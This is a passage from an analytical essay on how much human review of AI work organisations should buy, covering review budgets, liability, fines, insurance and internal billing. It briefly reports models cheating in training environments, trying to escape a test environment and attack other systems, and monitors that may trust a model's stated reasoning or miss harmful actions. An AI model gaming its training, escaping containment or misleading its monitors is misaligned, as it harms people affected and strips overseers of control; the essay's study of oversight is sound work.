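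More AI-written code can cause large losses even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose the invented company's AI writes 600 changes a month instead of 300, with the same 3% error rate. Its reviewers still have 175 hours for code, so they can read 233 changes, which is now 39% of the total instead of 78%. They still prevent $70,000 of loss a month, but the loss they don't prevent rises from $110,000 to $290,000.

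In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had discussed a series of outages in its online shop, some of them linked to AI-assisted changes. The newspaper said junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed the account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI-written code needs more review.

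Senior sign-off also moves the work to the people with the least time. If the invented company had two senior engineers, each with 60 hours a month for reviews, they could spend 24 minutes on each of the 300 changes, or the full 45 minutes on only 160 of them. A long queue would tempt them to approve changes without reading them, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with claims. It would be better to require their approval only for changes that could cause a serious outage, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

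Anthropic also had too little review of its models' training tasks, or environments, and faults were appearing faster than its reviewers could handle them. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before further use. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or ways for a model to cheat.

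To test how much harm such faults can do, the company then trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before this training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. This comparison makes the test better evidence than most case studies. The test still exaggerates the harm from ordinary lapses in review, since most environments in normal training are sound.

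### The cost of too much review

After an incident, managers often want people to check everything. At the invented company, this would take 1,250 hours a month. Reviewing only code changes and infrastructure commands takes 250 hours and prevents $240,000 of loss. The other 1,000 hours would cost $80,000 and prevent another $7,100. Unless the company hired enough new reviewers, the extra work would take reviewers' time away from code and commands, and overall losses would rise.

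Extra approval may not reduce failures. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, a large survey of people who build and run software, found that companies were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable performers if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve changes. It also found no evidence that formal approval led to fewer failed changes. The survey can't prove that approval boards do harm, because a company may set one up after a series of failures. But if the boards prevented many failures, the survey should probably have shown some sign of it.

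Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Its security software detected the intruders' programs and raised several alerts, but staff did not act on them, possibly because the security team received so many each day. The theft went on for about two weeks. A report by US Senate staff lists the missed warnings among several opportunities Target had to stop the attack.

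Pausing work until review catches up also costs money. After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped its riskier training runs for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. The company has not said how much this cost, but it was probably much more than testing the network connection beforehand would have cost.

### What the cases can prove

The way people found these failures limits what we can learn from them:

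| Case | Time before anyone noticed | Who noticed | Earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three test incidents | Up to about three months | Anthropic, after another company's disclosure | Automated review of some transcripts |
| January test incident | About seven months | Anthropic, while gathering files for METR | Automated review of some transcripts |
| Police tip | 72 days | Anthropic | A list of banned actions |
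| PocketOS database | Less than a day | PocketOS | No approval step |
| Cigna denials | Unknown | Journalists | A doctor's signature |
| Invented court cases | Two weeks | The opposing lawyers | A second lawyer's signature |
| Deloitte report | Several weeks | An outside academic | The client's acceptance |

Failures came to light quickly when they stopped a business from working or gave an opponent a reason to investigate. Other errors may never be found, so the known cases probably overstate the share of failures that are dramatic. They also omit unreviewed work that went well, such as an agent's week of staging work, because newspapers don't report it.

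Even a long list of failures can mislead if it leaves out the successes. Suppose 80% of companies that suffered a serious AI failure had only light review. If 80% of all companies have light review, then companies with light review failed no more often than the others. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,000 court cases involving material that AI invented. It shows that the problem is common enough to matter, but not how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, or whether firms with stricter checks made fewer mistakes.

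The security tests are unusual because we know how many runs there were. Unwanted attacks occurred in 6 of 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search and in 9 of 43 runs at AISI, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. The models, exercises and internet access all differed, so we can't tell which of these made AISI's tests more dangerous. But with a gap this large, a company shouldn't apply the failure rate from one kind of work to another.

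In several of the failures, a reviewer missed the error. A third lawyer who also read for grammar would not have helped in *Mata*, and a second doctor who also spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would not have helped in the claims case. These cases support better review, which may or may not take more hours. For PocketOS, the most useful fixes were narrower access and a way to undo deletions, neither of which uses reviewer time after setup.

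Hindsight also makes the right check look more obvious than it was. Testing the internet connection is easy to recommend now that we know it was open. Before the incidents, an open connection would have been one of dozens of possible faults in the test setup, each with its own check. A fair estimate of the work needed to prevent the incidents includes every check a sensible engineer would have listed, most of which would have found nothing.

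First explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Anthropic had already called for live monitoring in July, but a company relying only on the July account might have let its monitors take a model's written reasoning at face value.

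Nearly all the details of these incidents come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how the incidents look. It has agreed to give METR access to the transcripts and to employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Most companies that use AI agents will never have an outside investigator, so they need to collect better evidence themselves. For every serious error, they can record who found it and how much review the task had received. They can also record how much review a random sample of successful tasks received. They could then compare failure rates between lightly and closely reviewed work of the same kind.

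## Setting the total budget and deciding who pays

A company should add reviewer hours until the loss that one more hour of review would prevent, called the shadow price, falls to the cost of an hour. Records of past failures can show where the company checked too little, but not how many hours to buy.

The invented company pays $80 for an hour of oversight. Its shadow price, the loss that one more hour would prevent, is $400 until it has 250 hours a month and $33.60 after that. It should therefore increase its hours from 200 to 250 and stop there. The extra 50 hours would cost $4,000 and prevent $20,000 of loss.

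The refund screen adds about 17 hours to this total, because an hour spent on the refunds it flags prevents about $269 of loss. An hour on the refunds it passes would prevent less than $8. The best total is therefore about 267 hours at any hourly cost from $10 to $250, so the company doesn't need to know exactly how much training and desks add to its reviewers' wages.

These totals assume one review per task at the current length. If another 15 minutes raised the catch rate for code from 50% to 54%, as in the earlier example, longer reviews would take 75 more hours a month and prevent $96 of loss per extra hour. The company would gain only $1,200 a month, and it would lose money if the catch rate rose only to 53%. A second reader for infrastructure commands looks much better. If the two readers missed errors independently, the second would prevent $1,200 of loss per command for $40. The company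 can first use planted errors to test whether the readers' misses are independent.

The company has to add hours separately for random audits and for keeping the chance of a disaster below the directors' limit, because the stopping rule doesn't include the value of either.

### Paying more than the loss prevented

British safety law can require employers to spend past the break-even point on precautions. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution removes.

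HSE, the British safety regulator, has no formula for how far the cost of a precaution may exceed its benefit. As a starting point, its guidance suggests that a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit when the risk is to workers. When the risk is to the public, it suggests about two times for low risks and up to ten times for high ones.

With a factor of three, the invented company would keep buying review hours until an hour prevented less than $27 of loss. Without the screen, it would review every refund and pay $13,333 a month to prevent $5,600 of loss. With the screen, reviewing the other 1,800 refunds would cost nearly 11 times the loss prevented, which is too much even with a factor of ten.

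A company has little reason to apply this test to refunds, because nobody gains when it spends $3 to save $1. The margin makes more sense for injuries, which money cannot fully repair and which often happen to people who had no say in the risk. Suppose an AI agent adjusts drug pumps in a hospital, and a $50 review prevents an average of $30 of harm to patients. The review fails the break-even rule but passes with a factor of two, which raises the spending limit to $60.

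### What organisations spend now

Organisations rarely publish what they spend on checking AI work, and the available figures measure different things. One comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. Wilmers and colleagues describe "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026). The rise took six months, according to Neely's *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (2026).

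The 22% includes work other than oversight. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that an automatic classifier judged a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It counted reviewing and monitoring agents' work, but also planning for other agents, writing reusable instructions and documenting working methods. The figure leaves out the oversight an employee does by carefully reading the result of an ordinary coding session. It also counts sessions, so it is a poor measure of hours or money.

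Reading everything would cost far more than any company would pay. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents:

| Department | Reading time for one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours |
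| Engineering and research | 424 hours |

At $80 an hour, reading everything for one engineer would cost about $34,000 a week and keep more than ten people busy full-time.

The study also found that agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. This alone is a weak reason to hire reviewers, because an idle agent costs little. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Neely adds that the recorded wait can include a night when the employee has gone home. The company should pay to shorten the wait only where late work loses money.

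Anthropic's automated monitoring uses very little human time. Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that in August 2026, monitors covered all of the company's agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Even at an hour per case, 50 reviews would be little more than one full-time job. Monitors can miss harmful actions even when they cover every action, so these figures can't show whether 50 reviews are enough. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.

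Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. Safety work can include research as well as checks on agents, so the share used for oversight may be smaller.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A tenth of that would buy three hours of review at the invented company's rate. If such a researcher's agents do work that could cause serious losses, an employer can hardly object that three hours of review a day is too expensive by comparison.

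Estimates for the EU AI Act are much lower. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, that pays for two and a half to four hours a week, enough to review 12 to 20 job applications at 12 minutes each. A large employer would need many times that budget, or much quicker reviews. The Commission also expected the developer of a system worth about €170,000 to pay €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

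Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the law would cost a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Most of that was for setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have. The two estimates of the cost of review are therefore much closer than the totals suggest.

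Employees also spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its work. Vidmar (2026), in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, writes that AI saves 11 hours a week and that checking its work takes 6.4 of them. This is weak evidence, since the newsletter's summary does not name the survey behind these figures. Even if they are right, the 6.4 hours are wasted only if the losses they prevent are worth less than the employees' time.

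### When other people bear the loss

A company that follows the stopping rule exactly can still buy too little review if it counts only its own losses. Suppose the invented company bears 15% of the loss from bad code, and its customers bear the rest. Each code review costs $60 and prevents $300 of loss, but only $45 of that loss would fall on the company, so it stops reviewing code. This saves the company a net $4,500 a month and increases its customers' losses by $76,500 a month.

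The company might shorten its reviews instead of dropping them. The 20-minute review in the earlier example costs $26.67 and prevents $210 of loss, $31.50 of which the company would have borne. Customers would lose more than with full reviews, but they might not notice, because every code change would still have a reviewer's name on it.

This problem affects infrastructure commands less. Reviewing one costs $40 and prevents $3,000 of loss, so the company would keep doing it even if it bore only 2% of the loss. Outsiders are most at risk where review prevents losses worth only a few times its cost.

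Catalini and colleagues call for liability rules that make firms pay for rare, large losses, so that careful firms don't lose business to reckless ones.

### Making the company liable

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of a lawsuit works better than a safety rule. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, since they can then choose the cheapest precautions. It also costs less to administer, because courts get involved only after harm occurs. But it works badly when a company may escape a lawsuit or cannot pay for all the harm.

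Even weak liability would bring back some code reviews. If customers recovered a tenth of their losses, the company would bear 23.5% of the total, and a full review would cost it $60 and save it $70.50. It would still prefer the short review, because the last 25 minutes of a full review cost $33 and prevent $90 of loss, of which the company would bear only $21. Customers would have to recover about 26% of their losses before the company chose the full review. Many may never recover anything, because they can't tell that an AI's mistake caused their problem.

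A company's inability to pay matters most for disasters. In the earlier case, 1 bad infrastructure command in 100 costs $99 million, and the company has $20 million. With one review of each command, bad commands cause an average loss of about $100,000 a month. Even if the company were liable for everything, its own average loss would be only about $21,000 a month, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It would therefore refuse to pay $50,000 a month for backups that prevented nearly all the harm. Higher damages would not help, since the company could not pay those either.

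Courts and legislators also have to choose between the AI's developer and the operator, meaning the person or company that uses it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice. An expert, such as a doctor, gets a recommendation from an AI and can pay to check whether it rests on false information. The developer can invest in making the AI more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it has invested.

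If the operator is liable, it has the right incentive to check the AI's work, because it pays for the errors it misses. But the developer then has too little reason to improve the AI. Making the developer liable leads it to invest more, and the operator checks less. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability is better only when it leads the operator to check and those checks are critical. Once the AI is accurate enough to work without supervision, the developer should be liable.

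In their model, a more accurate AI can make matters worse if it leads operators to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Better human checking can also lead the developer to invest too little in accuracy. A mixed scheme, in which the developer pays unless the operator failed to supervise the AI, is attractive in theory, but a court would need to know whether anyone really supervised it. Records of how long each review took would be better evidence than signatures.

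De Chiara and colleagues credit Hay and Spier with an earlier, partial solution to the bankruptcy problem, which is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves towards developer liability. It applies to products, including software and AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove that the producer was at fault. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property, not businesses for lost sales, so it would not cover most losses from the invented company's code. The European Commission withdrew a broader proposal on AI liability.

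### Fines and required reviews

A regulator can fine a company without waiting for each victim to sue. In the code example, each review costs the company $15 more than it saves, and 1.5% of reviews stop a bad change. An average fine of $1,000 per bad change that reached customers would make up the difference. If the regulator discovered only one in 50 of those changes, each fine would have to be $50,000. A fine too large for the company to pay has the same weakness as liability.

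The regulator could instead fine the company for skipping a review, which is easier to detect. If it inspected one code change in 100, a fine of $1,500 for each missing review would be enough to make the company pay for full reviews. But the company could avoid the fine by having someone click "approve" after a few seconds. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, so a rule requiring only a signature would not have changed anything there.

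Required minimums can protect outsiders when victims can't trace the harm or the company can't pay for it. They do more harm than good when the regulator picks the wrong tasks. For example, a law that required the invented company to review everything would cost it far more than the losses the extra reviews prevented. It would also delay correct refunds, and attackers might exploit a security flaw while the fix waited for review.

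Anthropic has argued that requiring approval for every agent action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from a lighter rule, but its experiment with 1,053 testers supports the argument. People blocked so few dangerous commands that legally requiring their approval would have prevented little harm. The argument is weaker against a requirement to catch a set share of planted errors, because the company could use whatever mix of people and software worked best.

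Someone outside the company would have to run that test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of the most advanced models engage at least one independent evaluator, and that governments and industry make sure evaluators have funding. The source of that funding can affect what evaluators report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could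 likewise pay into a common fund that chooses their evaluators.

### Insurance

An insurer that can see how a company checks its AI can charge higher premiums for weaker checks before anything goes wrong. Suppose a policy covers the full $20,000 loss from each bad code change, including customers' losses, and the insurer expects to pay $600 per unreviewed change and $300 per reviewed one. If premiums reflect that difference, each $60 review saves the company $300 in premiums.

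If the insurer can't tell whether anyone reviews the code, insurance makes the problem worse, because the company pays the same premium either way and has no loss of its own to prevent. A deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself, can fix this. With a deductible of at least $4,000 per bad change, the review again saves the company at least as much as it costs.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that will never have to compensate its customers has no reason to insure their losses. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that a company with few assets may also buy too little insurance, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Lawmakers can require a minimum amount of insurance, as they do for drivers.

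Many insurers have tried to avoid AI risk rather than price it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover when generative AI causes injury, property damage or harms such as defamation. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An exclusion leaves the company using AI with the whole loss. That gives it a good reason to check the AI's work more, but victims go unpaid if the company goes bankrupt.

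Specialist insurers offer cover for AI, usually after testing it. Armilla, which sells policies through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a model and can pay out if it later performs well below its assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to the AIUC-1 standard, which requires certified companies to undergo new technical tests at least every quarter. Terms like these mainly reward companies for having reliable AI. An insurer that also wanted attentive reviewers could ask a company what share of planted errors its reviewers catch and how long they spend on each case on average.

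AI insurance will stay hard to price while insurers have few claims to learn from. Pricing is also difficult because one faulty model can cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not 10,000 losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

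### Billing teams for the review they need

Inside a company, each team can pass its costs on to others, much as the company can to outsiders. If a team isn't charged for reviews, neither the team nor its agents have a reason to send fewer or clearer requests. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes from the Anthropic study complained that agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same urgency, whether they need a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger.

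Charging only for review hours solves that problem but creates a worse one. The sales team in the earlier example would still choose to have only a sample of its quotations reviewed, because it would not be charged for the losses from the extra errors.

The company should therefore bill teams for both the review and the average loss from errors that still get through, including losses to outsiders:

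| Code change | Review | Average remaining loss | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Full review | $60 | $300 | $360 |
| Full review, after halving the error rate | $60 | $150 | $210 |

The team now chooses the review on its own. The team also saves $150 per change if it halves the AI's errors, for example by writing clearer instructions or adding tests.

The hourly rate teams pay for review should depend on whether the company can hire more reviewers. While it has only 200 hours, it should charge the shadow price of $400 an hour, so that a team doesn't take an hour from code review for a check worth $100. Once it can buy as many hours as it wants, it should charge what they cost, $80 an hour, because a higher rate would lead teams to turn down reviews that are worth buying.

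Billing teams for average losses is fairer than billing them for actual losses, because a small team could go years without a bad infrastructure command and then owe more than its annual budget for one. The averages should come from random audits run by another department, because if the bill depended on the errors a team reported, the easiest way to lower it would be to stop reporting them.
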